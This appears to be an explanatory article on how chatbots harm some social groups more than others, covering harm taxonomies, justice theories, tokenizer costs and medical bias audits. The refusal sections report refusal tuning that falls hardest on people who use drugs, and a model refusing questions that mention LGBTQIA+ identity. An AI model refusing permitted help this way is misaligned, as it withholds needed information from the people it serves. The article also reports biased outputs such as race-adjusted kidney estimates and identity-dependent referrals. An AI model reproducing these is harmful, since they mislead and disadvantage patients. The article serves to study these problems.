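# Conversational AI and injustice: how chatbots can harm some social groups more than others

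## What is conversational AI used for, and when is an unequal harm unjust?

Conversational AI, commonly called a chatbot, is software that answers people in ordinary language over several turns. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot are general-purpose examples, and many hospitals, public agencies and employers run narrower ones. People ask chatbots what a rash might be, whether they qualify for a benefit, what salary to request and whether a landlord can keep a deposit. Some of the answers cause harm, which may affect some social groups more than others, though the evidence on this conflicts. Whether an unequal harm is also unjust depends on one's view of what justice requires.

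### How a chatbot works

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that engineers train on a vast body of text to predict the next piece of text. The model picks up grammar, many facts and the habits of the people who wrote the text, including how they write about women, migrants or disabled people. At this stage, the model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then tune it to behave like an assistant. Typically, raters compare sample answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those. What the raters find helpful, polite or safe therefore strongly influences the answers every later user gets.

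A business that offers a chatbot also writes operator instructions, which the model receives before the user's message and the user normally never sees. A pharmacy chain might instruct its chatbot to refer every dosage question to a pharmacist. Many chatbots also store information from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how ChatGPT can create memories from health conversations and how users in the United States can let it use their medical records. Two people can therefore type the same question and get different answers, because the model receives different text along with it. The same person can also get different answers by asking twice, because the software picks its words with some randomness.

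Earlier chatbots were simpler. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist, looked for keywords and fitted the user's own words into prepared replies. Later "retrieval-based" bots used machine learning to interpret the question but still chose from answers that people had written. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots*, rate bias as low in both designs and high in chatbots that run on language models, which compose new replies. This rating is rough, and a scripted bot can still fail anyone whose spelling or phrasing its designers did not foresee. But its owner can read the whole script and correct it, whereas nobody can read everything a language model might write, so finding out how a modern chatbot serves different groups requires testing it on samples.

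The conversational form seems to matter as well as the model. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) compares several classes of AI system, and chatbots that run on language models are the only class it links strongly to every category of harm it considers.

### Who uses chatbots, and for what

By the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the Polish trade outlet Press.pl. People routinely ask it about health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about health care, and by July OpenAI counted more than 300 million people a week asking health questions.

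*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a random sample of over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot from January 2026. A language model sorted summaries of the conversations into twelve purposes. The most common was general information, at just over 40%. Nearly one in five conversations concerned personal symptoms or conditions, which is probably an undercount, since someone who asks what high cholesterol means may have just received a test result. One in seven of these personal queries was about somebody else, such as a child or an aging parent. Questions about symptoms and emotional health rose in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. The study did not examine what people did with the answers, and its coarse, de-identified data cannot show which social groups were asking.

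Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use was more common among Asian (56%), Hispanic (39%) and Black adults (35%) than among white adults (29%), though the Asian figure covers only English speakers. It was also more common among upper-income adults (48%) than lower-income adults (28%).

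People with limited access to care also turn to chatbots for health advice, although the income figures might suggest that mainly better-off people do. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that a fifth of people who use AI for health give cost or access as a major reason, with larger shares among young people and those on low incomes. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports from the same poll that 40% of uninsured adults had sought health information from AI, compared with 31% of insured adults. Age may explain some of that gap, because younger adults use these tools more. Still, a separate Gallup survey, summarized in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), found that 14% of recent users had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit.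 A chatbot's mistake matters more for those people because a professional is less likely to catch it.

### Kinds of harm, and who bears them

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found broad agreement on the meaning of allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm.

Allocative harm occurs when a group gets less of some good, such as care, money or a referral. A clinic's chatbot would cause this harm if it recommended a specialist less often to patients who mention living in public housing. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) counts information among the goods that a system can withhold. This is important for chatbots because they mostly provide information.

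In representational harm, the system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. Suppose a council officer asks for ten training scenarios about benefit fraud and the chatbot makes the fraudster a migrant in nine of them. The scenarios stereotype migrants, even though no migrant has lost any money. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), from Microsoft Research, distinguishes a system's behavior from its effects in the world. Counting the scenarios measures the behavior, but more research would be needed to find out whether the officers who read them came to think worse of migrants.

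A chatbot causes quality-of-service harm when it works less well for one group of users than for another. It might answer a question about a tax credit in standard English but misread the same question in Nigerian Pidgin, so that the user has to rephrase it several times. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such gaps can lead to the other kinds of harm. For example, the Pidgin speaker loses money if they give up and never claim the credit.

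Scholars differ on how much these definitions should include. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) ties both allocative and representational harm to existing patterns of injustice or subordination, so anything that meets its definitions is already suspect. The playbook's definition of allocative harm requires only an unequal distribution between groups. This second definition seems more useful here because it leaves open whether a particular gap is unjust.

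All of this also applies to people other than the user. Researchers call fairness toward the user "first-person fairness". But a manager may paste in job applications and ask for a ranking, or a landlord may ask how to judge a tenant's references. The applicants and the tenant probably don't know that a chatbot was involved, and they have no chance to correct it. Caregiving falls in between. When a mother asks about her son's fever, he is not the user and nobody is ranking him against anyone, but he bears the consequences of a bad answer.

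### Difference, unequal treatment and unequal impact

A chatbot treats people unequally when it answers them differently because of their group, even though everything relevant is the same. If it warns a woman in late pregnancy against ibuprofen but doesn't warn a man with the same headache, that isn't unequal treatment, because there is a good medical reason for the difference. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as relevant. Age is clearly relevant to chest pain, for example, but doctors can disagree about whether ethnicity or postcode is.

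In unequal impact, the chatbot answers everyone in the same way, but the harm falls more heavily on one group. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) gives the example of fasting, which carries little risk for a healthy adult but serious risk for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. This difference between individuals becomes a difference between groups when the vulnerability, or the lack of anyone to correct a mistake, is more common in one group than in another.

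A chatbot that makes mistakes at the same rate for two groups can still harm one of them much more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot wrongly reassures 2% of people who have a dangerous symptom. It makes 200 mistakes among 10,000 such people with a regular doctor, and another 200 among 10,000 without one. If nine in ten of the people with a doctor check the answer anyway, 20 mistakes go uncorrected. If only half of those without a doctor find someone to ask, 100 go uncorrected, which is five times as many.

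*A Medical Ethics Framework for Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs and McHardy, 2023) defines discrimination as different recommendations or a higher error rate based on the patient's group. This definition covers two different problems, since a chatbot could recommend the same thing to everyone and still be wrong more often about one group, for instance because the standard advice rests on research that left that group out.

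None of these gaps is automatically an injustice. Older people ask more about arthritis, so errors about arthritis mostly affect them. Few people would call that unjust if the developer took as much care over arthritis as over other topics. Formal definitions of fairness can help measure some of these distinctions, but choosing between the definitions already requires a view of what is unfair.

### What makes an unequal harm unjust?

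A long tradition, whose central modern figure is John Rawls, treats justice largely as a matter of who gets what. On this view, an unequal harm is unjust when it leaves a group with less than its fair share of some good. Defenders of this view still have to say which good they mean, because equal advice, equally accurate advice and equal health afterwards are quite different goals.

Elizabeth Anderson and other "relational" egalitarians care more about whether people relate to one another as equals. On this view, a chatbot that treats a Black patient's pain as exaggerated wrongs the patient, even if the patient ends up with the right treatment. Dismissing what people say about their own lives is a form of epistemic injustice, which wrongs them as people who know things. However, a language model may have no attitudes, so it is not obvious that it can disrespect anybody. Defenders of the view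 can reply that the disrespect lies in what the answer communicates, or in the indifference of the people who released the system without checking it.

On a structural view, which draws heavily on Iris Marion Young, an unequal harm is unjust when the chatbot deepens disadvantage that institutions already produce, often without anyone breaking a rule. Gross (2024) takes a similar position in *A powerful potion for a potent problem*, arguing that distributive and other current approaches do too little about AI in health care and that a better approach would address root causes.

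These views often agree, but not always. Suppose two 55-year-olds each tell a chatbot that their chest tightens when they climb stairs. One has insurance and a cardiologist, and the other has neither. The chatbot tells both that the pain is probably muscular and that they should mention it to their doctor in the next few weeks. This advice understates the urgency for both of them. The insured person phones the cardiologist and has a test within days, while the uninsured person waits and has a heart attack.

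Someone concerned with equal respect may think the answer was careless but did no special wrong to the uninsured person, since both people got the same answer. On the structural view, the answer looks unjust because it assumed access to a doctor, which only one of them had, and so made an existing disadvantage worse. The distributive view could support either conclusion, because the two people got equal shares of advice but very unequal shares of protection.

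Suppose instead that the two differ only in sex, and that the chatbot sends the man to hospital but attributes the woman's pain to anxiety. Both pains turn out to be harmless. Judged by results, the woman did better, since she avoided a night in a waiting room and a large bill. She still has a complaint about respect, because the chatbot treated the same symptoms as less serious in her case for no good reason. Whether she has a structural complaint depends on whether doctors already tend to dismiss women's symptoms this way.

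The view one takes affects what one would test for. Swapping the patient's sex in an otherwise identical question would detect the problem with the anxiety answer but not the harm to the uninsured person, because that harm doesn't depend on identity.

### Reproducing an old injustice and creating a new one

A chatbot reproduces an injustice when it continues a disadvantage that people or institutions already impose. Gross illustrates this with an older kind of AI system, a program used in US hospitals to find patients who would benefit from extra care. The program gave Black patients very low risk scores, and they missed out on that care. A chatbot that repeated this pattern in its referrals would continue the same kind of injustice.

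Conversational AI creates an injustice when it introduces a disadvantage that was not there before. If a chatbot that does not understand Pidgin replaced a clerk who does, people who used to get a straight answer would stop getting one. Other cases are harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI offered paying users the model it described as its strongest yet for health, and free users a different one. That created a new difference between people who can pay and people who cannot, although the free model had also improved.

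Scale blurs the distinction between injustices that a chatbot creates and those it reproduces, because a chatbot can spread an old injustice further than before. A prejudiced doctor affects only their own patients, some of whom can go elsewhere, while a widely used model can repeat the same prejudice to millions of people at once. Switching to a second chatbot may not help, since it may run on the same model. The distinction still matters when deciding what to do, because withdrawing a chatbot can end an injustice it created, provided the older service still exists. If the chatbot was reproducing an old injustice, withdrawing it sends people back to the institutions where the pattern began, and they may fare worse there.

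## How does a chatbot come to harm one group more than another?

A chatbot can harm one group more than another without anyone intending it. Some of the causes lie in how developers build the model, and others in the lives of the people who use it. Their effects multiply, which a simple formula makes clear. For each kind of question that a group asks, such as questions about medicines or about rent, multiply four things together, then add up the results:

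expected harm to a group = sum, over kinds of question, of (how often the group asks × chance of a bad answer × chance of acting on it × severity)

A refusal counts as a bad answer if the person needed help, and "acting on it" includes staying at home because the answer was reassuring. If one group is 1.5 times as high as another on each of the four terms, it suffers about five times the harm, even though each gap is modest. The formula works for allocative and quality-of-service harm but fits representational harm less well, because an insult hurts whether or not the reader acts on it.

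### Old prejudice in the training text

Language models learn from text that includes medical claims doctors have since abandoned. One such claim involves kidney function, which doctors estimate from a blood test and the patient's age and sex. A widely used equation from 2009 raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients. A higher estimate makes failing kidneys look healthier, which can delay treatment. Medical societies dropped the adjustment in 2021 because the biological assumption behind it was wrong, but older textbooks and web pages still contain it.

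In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested whether chatbots would repeat race-based medical claims. Four physicians wrote nine questions about discredited formulas and about false beliefs that earlier research had found among medical trainees. The team asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, and two physicians checked every answer. All four models made race-based claims at least some of the time. Both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race to calculate kidney function, and some of their answers justified this with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass. All four models described racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist. But all four correctly rejected the myth that white people have larger brains, and GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds in all five runs.

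Old prejudice can lead to both unequal treatment and unequal impact. The models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black patient, which is unequal treatment. They gave the race-based kidney equation even when the question mentioned no race. Anyone who asked might get the same outdated equation, but it would mainly harm Black patients, which is unequal impact. An audit that only compares answers about Black and white patients could miss this.

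The models in that study are long out of date, and later tests have had mixed results. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, made up 20,000 patients and asked three models, now also old, to estimate each patient's kidney function from their age, sex, race and blood result. With everything else equal, GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients. This is almost exactly the old adjustment, which suggests that GPT-4 learned it from texts that used it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates were 22.7% higher, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro's were only 0.8% higher.

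False beliefs about race don't always change a chatbot's advice. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) gave two models a questionnaire that 222 medical trainees had already answered. Gemini Pro rated 24% of the false statements about racial biology as true, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. Yet neither the models nor the trainees rated Black patients' pain lower overall. Both were less likely to give Black patients a high pain rating only when false beliefs were present.

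Newer models seem to recognize race-based medicine. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed*, a benchmark of 167 items, tests whether a model can identify medical answers that rely on harmful racial reasoning. Stanford lists it as saturated, which normally means that models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. However, a model that recognizes this reasoning may still use it in its own answers.

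Stereotypes seem more persistent. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports on 36,000 short patient cases that two newer models wrote about 18 medical conditions. The share of Black patients was typically 44 percentage points higher than in US statistics for OpenAI's o3-mini and 31 points higher for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study had found a gap of 15 points for GPT-4. The models may have been describing what they treated as a typical patient instead of a representative sample, so this is weaker evidence of prejudice than it appears. Students who learned from these cases might still come to expect lupus mainly in Black patients.

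There is good evidence that models have repeated debunked medical claims. They very likely learned these claims from their training text, but outsiders can't confirm this because developers rarely disclose what that text was.

### Languages and groups that appear rarely

A model learns less about languages and groups that seldom appear in its training text. Speakers of some languages are also at a disadvantage before the model processes their question. Software called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary from mostly English text, so a common English word tends to be one token, while a word in Odia, a language of eastern India, may be split into many.

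Businesses that build on a model generally pay per token, so the same conversation costs more in languages that need more tokens. It also takes longer, and less of it fits within the model's token limit. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) was an early study of these unequal prices. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured the gap again by counting tokens in professional translations of the same 2,009 sentences. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and Sarvam-30B is a model built for Indian languages.

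| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

*Tokens needed for the same content, where English = 1 (Arimbur and colleagues).*

The newer OpenAI tokenizer helped Hindi speakers a great deal but didn't help Santali speakers. The same Odia sentences need far fewer tokens in the Sarvam column, which suggests that most of the gap comes from design choices. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a support service with 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia. People who use a chatbot directly don't usually pay by the token, but a clinic or charity that wants to offer a service in Odia does, and the cost may lead it to choose a weaker model or drop the idea.

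Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that every African language tested needed more tokens per word than English on each of 11 tokenizers. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median African language needed 1.88 times as many as English, and Amharic needed 7.36 times as many. But one Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English, so the same message in Amharic probably needs less than 7.36 times as many tokens.

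Extra tokens don't seem to make the answers less accurate. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation between the token penalty and GPT-4o's scores on three tests. Wolof and Swahili need about the same number of tokens, yet GPT-4o averaged 37% in Wolof and 74% in Swahili. Amharic scored 59% despite its very high token count. Somide attributes the differences to the amount of training text in each language, which is plausible, although the study did not measure it. If so, a better tokenizer would make a Wolof chatbot cheaper without making it much more accurate.

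Both problems are mainly forms of unequal impact, because the same software and price per token apply to everyone. The token counts are reliable, and anybody can repeat them. It is much less clear how many people lose a service or follow bad advice as a result. Tests that are supposed to protect small groups can also leave them out. For example, the patient cases that Docking and colleagues analyzed were not sorted in a way that could show anything about Native American, multiracial or transgender patients.

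### Human ratings and refusals

When developers tune a model on people's ratings of sample answers, the raters can only reward what they recognize as good. A rater who doesn't know that the kidney equation changed may prefer a fluent answer that uses the old one. Raters who dislike blunt speech may push the model toward politeness that other users find evasive.

Ratings can also remove prejudice. Omiye and colleagues suggest that ratings may have corrected some answers on sensitive subjects, such as race and genetics, where misinformation is well known. This would fit their results, since the models did well on the notorious myth about race and brain size but badly on kidney equations, which few raters without medical training could check.

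Tuning also teaches a model when to refuse. Suppose a developer rewards it for declining questions about injecting drugs. The rule is the same for everybody, but people who use drugs and needle exchange workers will be refused much more often than other people. This is unequal impact. It would become unequal treatment if the model refused the same question more readily when one group asked it.

Developers seldom publish who their raters were or what instructions they followed, so outsiders mostly have to guess how much of any particular gap comes from the ratings.

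### Inferring who is asking

In implicit personalization, a chatbot infers things about users that they have not stated and adapts its answers accordingly. This can be useful, since someone who mentions their homework may want a simpler explanation, but the inference may also rest on a stereotype.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether chatbots infer a user's social group from the topics the user raises. The study used 14,000 artificial conversations and three small open models. In each conversation, a user asked for advice on food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Sometimes all the topics matched a stereotype about one group, such as miso soup for Asian users. To find out which group the model associated with the user, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity. With Google's Gemma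 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of conversations after neutral topics and 98.8% after stereotypically Asian ones. With Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

Users would hardly notice these inferences by asking. When the simulated user asked about their own race, gender, age or class, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user talked about stereotypically Asian things and then asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about K-pop and Korean street food. Safety tuning may have taught the models not to name a user's race without stopping them from inferring it.

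Stating their identity reduced the problem for users but did not always solve it. When the topics were stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe still found the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations with Llama. The researchers could largely correct this by adjusting the model's internal activity toward the stated identity. When users had not stated an identity, the researchers tried adjusting the activity toward having no information about it, but the model's answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

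Models make similar inferences from medical records. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, took facts about work, family and habits from 958 French records, removed the signs of gender and asked nine open models to guess each patient's gender. The models could answer "uncertain", and two mostly gave answers at or near that option. But most linked manual workers with men and homemakers with women, as did several of the nine human volunteers. In a separate example, a model suggested menstrual problems for a patient whose record listed him as male.

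Memory can carry such inferences from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that ChatGPT stores details that users ask it to remember and others that it selects as potentially useful. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested the emotional understanding of 15 models after adding user profiles to their memory. Scores changed significantly in 11 models, nearly always for the worse. The models also changed their answers more often when the profile described someone facing economic or social barriers.

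A chatbot treats people unequally when it gives someone a different answer because of an irrelevant inference about their group. The evidence that models make these inferences is fairly strong, at least for open models. The size of the harm is harder to establish, partly because measurements depend on how the researcher signals the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the measured gap between racial groups can change in size, or even reverse, when the signal changes. According to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), very explicit signals produce more bias than subtle ones, although real users may seldom state their identity so plainly. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (June 2026), however, found no significant differences by race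 in GPT-5's diagnoses from text alone.

### What users ask, disclose and can check

Other differences come from the users, who ask about different things and disclose different amounts. A migrant without papers may not mention that an injury happened at work. Someone whose partner reads their phone may leave out the reason for a question. The chatbot then gives standard advice that doesn't account for these circumstances.

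Users also differ in how well they can judge an answer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) argues that patients need specific skills for this, such as knowing when to confirm an answer with a person. It warns that without support for patients, AI could widen existing gaps by age, education, language and income. This is a hypothesis, and no validated test of these skills exists yet. The most common questionnaire about using online health information dates from 2006 and measures how competent people feel, and people tend to overestimate their competence. Skill also has limits, because a person can rightly doubt an answer and still have nobody to ask.

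With new invented numbers, the formula can extend the earlier comparison of people with and without a regular doctor to several kinds of question. Suppose that people in two groups each ask a chatbot four questions a year about symptoms and five about medicines. It gives a bad answer to 5% of the symptom questions and 2% of the medicine questions, whichever group is asking. Acting on a bad answer costs ten days of illness for symptoms and five for medicines. People in the first group have a doctor and act on 30% of the bad answers. People in the second have no doctor and act on 60%. The expected harm per person per year is:

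- **With a doctor:** (4 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 10) + (5 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 5) = 0.75 days of illness
- **Without a doctor:** (4 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 10) + (5 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 5) = 1.5 days of illness

The second group suffers twice the harm, although the chatbot is equally accurate for both. If its members also asked about symptoms twice as often, because they had no one else to ask, their figure would rise to 2.7 days, or 3.6 times that of the first group. For accuracy alone to equalize the harm in the original example, the chatbot would have to be wrong half as often for people without a doctor. A free nurse hotline might also equalize the harm by letting them check more answers.

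In this example, the chatbot harms one group more without treating it differently. Some groups' lower access to care is well documented in surveys, and the calculation holds if those groups also act on more bad answers. That is plausible, but researchers rarely track what users do with an answer, so there are no reliable figures yet to replace the invented 30% and 60%. The formula also leaves out benefits, which may be larger for people who have no doctor.

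### One model, millions of users

Reliance on one model can also weaken second opinions, which help because human advisers don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two doctors each independently miss a condition in 5% of patients. Someone who sees both has a one in 400 chance that both will miss it. If both doctors instead follow the same model, and it misses the same 5% of patients each time, the chance is one in 20. If the model mostly misses the condition in women, they will have trouble finding a clinic that gets it right. In terms of the formula, people act on more bad answers because fewer of them hear a better one.

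Real models are less uniform than this. Omiye and colleagues found that some errors appeared in only a few of the five runs, so asking again could produce a correct answer, though the user might not know which answer to believe. Checking a second company's model can also help. Anyone who compared the kidney estimates from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro would have noticed something was wrong.

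But models from different companies often share their mistakes, perhaps because they learn from similar text. All four models in the 2023 study failed on both kidney function and lung capacity. The patient cases from o3-mini, made by an American company, and DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese one, exaggerated the share of Black patients in much the same way. These studies compared models and did not follow people who consulted several of them, so they offer only indirect evidence that people lose the benefit of a second opinion. Relying on one model spreads any unequal treatment or unequal impact already present in its answers, but would not create a gap between groups if those answers harmed everyone equally.

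One advantage of a shared system is that its owner can correct it everywhere at once. In an interview with Stanford Medicine, the epidemiologist Eleni Linos recalled that early phone assistants such as Siri handled questions about suicide or domestic violence much worse than questions about a broken leg. Within about a week of a study she co-authored on the problem, Apple changed its iPhones to direct people to the right helplines around the world, faster than any health system could retrain its doctors. But Apple had a published study to act on, and an error that affects only Santali speakers may go unreported for much longer.

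## Does medical advice change when only the patient's identity changes?

It can, but the evidence conflicts. In several audits from 2025, language models changed their medical recommendations when researchers changed only a patient's income, housing or gender identity. Some careful audits from 2026 found almost no difference by race or sex. Nearly all of this research uses counterfactual audits, in which researchers change only a person's apparent identity in a prompt and compare the answers. This method can detect unequal treatment but not unequal impact, where the same answer harms some groups more than others.

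### How a counterfactual audit works

Researchers start with a vignette, a short written case. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) includes one about a 38-year-old who has had sudden pain in the left side for three hours. The pain spreads to the groin, the patient has vomited twice and keeps pacing the room, and a test shows blood in the urine. These are typical signs of a kidney stone. One version of the prompt describes the patient as a White man and another as a Black man, and every other word is the same. Answering as an emergency physician, the model rates the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chooses between no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid and a strong opioid.

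A thorough audit then goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers send each version to the model several times, because its answers vary.
2. They pair each answer about the Black patient with one about the White patient and record the difference. If the model rates the pain 7 for the Black patient and 8 for the White patient, the difference is −1.
3. They repeat this with other cases and average the differences, since a gap on one case may be a quirk of that case.
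4. They count the pairs in which the answer changed at all. This share is the flip rate.
5. They send the identical prompt again and count how often the answer changes anyway. This is the noise floor.
6. If they have made many comparisons, they apply a stricter statistical test, because some gaps will look meaningful by luck.

Few audits include the fifth step, which turns out to matter a great deal.

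An identity cue is anything in the prompt that signals the patient's group. Here it is a plain label, but it could also be a name or a line about where the patient lives. If the model's answers differ by more than chance would explain, the cue must have caused the difference, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The difference may still have a good medical reason, so auditors try to choose cases in which identity shouldn't affect the answer.

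### Audits that found differences

Some early models gave different medical answers when only the patient's race changed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, had GPT-3.5 write reports on 200 patients, varying each patient's race. The model reworded the patient's history in a biased way in 16 cases and gave markedly different diagnoses in 21. It also linked Black men to a safari trip in South Africa that had no basis in their records.

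Omar and colleagues published a much larger audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from the researchers' own institution, describes how they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They suggested advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients with the same symptoms. Some models also recommended more care, especially mental health evaluations, for certain groups without a medical reason.

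In the same audit, the models sent patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care or invasive treatment more often than clinical reasoning supported, according to a summary in *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The models also recommended mental health interventions for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically appropriate, according to a summary in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025).

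The missing scans are a clear case of allocative harm if the patients needed them. The extra mental health referrals are harder to classify, because a referral can help. But if a model attributes a gay man's chest pain to distress, it repeats a stereotype and may delay the right diagnosis. Mount Sinai describes the changes as occasional, and the researchers call their results a snapshot of how the models behaved.

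Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, found a similar pattern in digestive medicine. They used 100 invented cases, each in a neutral version and 33 versions with a stated identity. Ten models answered four questions about every version, which makes 136,000 responses. The questions were whether the bowel disorder was functional (meaning that it has no visible physical cause), whether the patient needed more tests, whether they needed an endoscopy, and whether they should see a mental health professional. The clearest differences were in the mental health question:

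| Patient's stated identity | Odds ratio for a mental health referral |
|---|---|
| Black and homeless | 1.63 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 |
| Low income | 1.49 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 |

*Compared with the same case without any stated identity, where the odds ratio is 1 (Levartovsky and colleagues).*

An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If the models referred 20% of patients in the neutral version, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean that they referred about 29% of Black homeless patients. Homeless patients of every race had significantly higher odds of referral. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the emergency audit, so this study is not fully independent confirmation of it. OpenAI's o1 wrote all the cases, although two senior physicians reviewed them. The team tried only one wording of each question.

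To look more closely at LGBTQIA+ patients, Chang and colleagues gave four models from 2024 a set of 38 prompts, mostly in pairs with and without an identity term. Depending on the model, medically trained reviewers judged 43–62% of the answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47–65% when it didn't, so the models did about equally badly on both sets. But the reviewers generally flagged more answers as biased when the prompt mentioned an identity, and those answers included the worst examples of bias. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, said that COVID-19 was worth considering for a man with a cough "especially given" his multiple male partners. It also refused three questions that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none that didn't. With only 21 prompts in one set and 17 in the other, we can't conclude much from small differences.

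In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), Liu, Zheng and colleagues gave three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, 19 cases while varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran each version 25 times. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. Qwen accounted for most of this gap. The researchers interpret it as a possible refusal to treat people who might not pay. Patients from ethnic minorities and those with low incomes were also referred more often, but only by about one point. The models agreed slightly more strongly that pain treatment was needed when the patient was a man. Unlike the nine models in the emergency audit, they did not recommend scans more often for richer patients.

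Liu and colleagues also found differences that did not consistently favor any group. Changing the patient's background altered how highly the models ranked the correct diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases. In one case, where the patient was having a panic attack, Qwen put this among its top three diagnoses 98% of the time for patients who had only been to primary school, but 31% of the time for university graduates. In other cases a different group did worse. This is still unequal treatment, because a patient can get a worse diagnosis on account of their background.

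In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of the records of about 200 real emergency patients, covering two sexes and six racial groups, for a total of 2,280 cases. Seven models then rated how urgently each patient needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Some racial differences ran in an unexpected direction. GPT-4o mini, for example, rated Native Hawaiian women as needing more urgent care than White men with identical symptoms, with average ratings of 2.38 and 3.05 respectively.

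Lee and colleagues' figures show White men as the lowest priority in only three of the seven models, once in a tie with Asian men, although the researchers write that this was true of all the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences between groups. Llama 3.1 did, but its group averages were all within 0.06 of a level, which would hardly affect anyone's place in the queue. The researchers suggest that safety tuning may have taught some models to favor minority groups, but they did not test this.

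### Audits that found almost no difference

Young and Matthews chose to study pain because it has no objective test and because US clinicians have long undertreated it in minority patients. In their first study, four models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers assessed six cases. The patients were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female. Some prompts stated these identities, and others gave only a name, such as Todd Walsh or Lakisha Washington. No difference from the White male patient was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.12 points out of 10.

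The second study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, with some models run under different settings, such as step-by-step reasoning on or off. It added 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a dataset built to test for bias in pain care. The models gave 58,080 responses, from which Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between patients. Of these, 25 looked significant on their own, but none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons across the whole study. On the clinician-written cases, no group's average pain rating differed from that of White men by more than 0.17 points.

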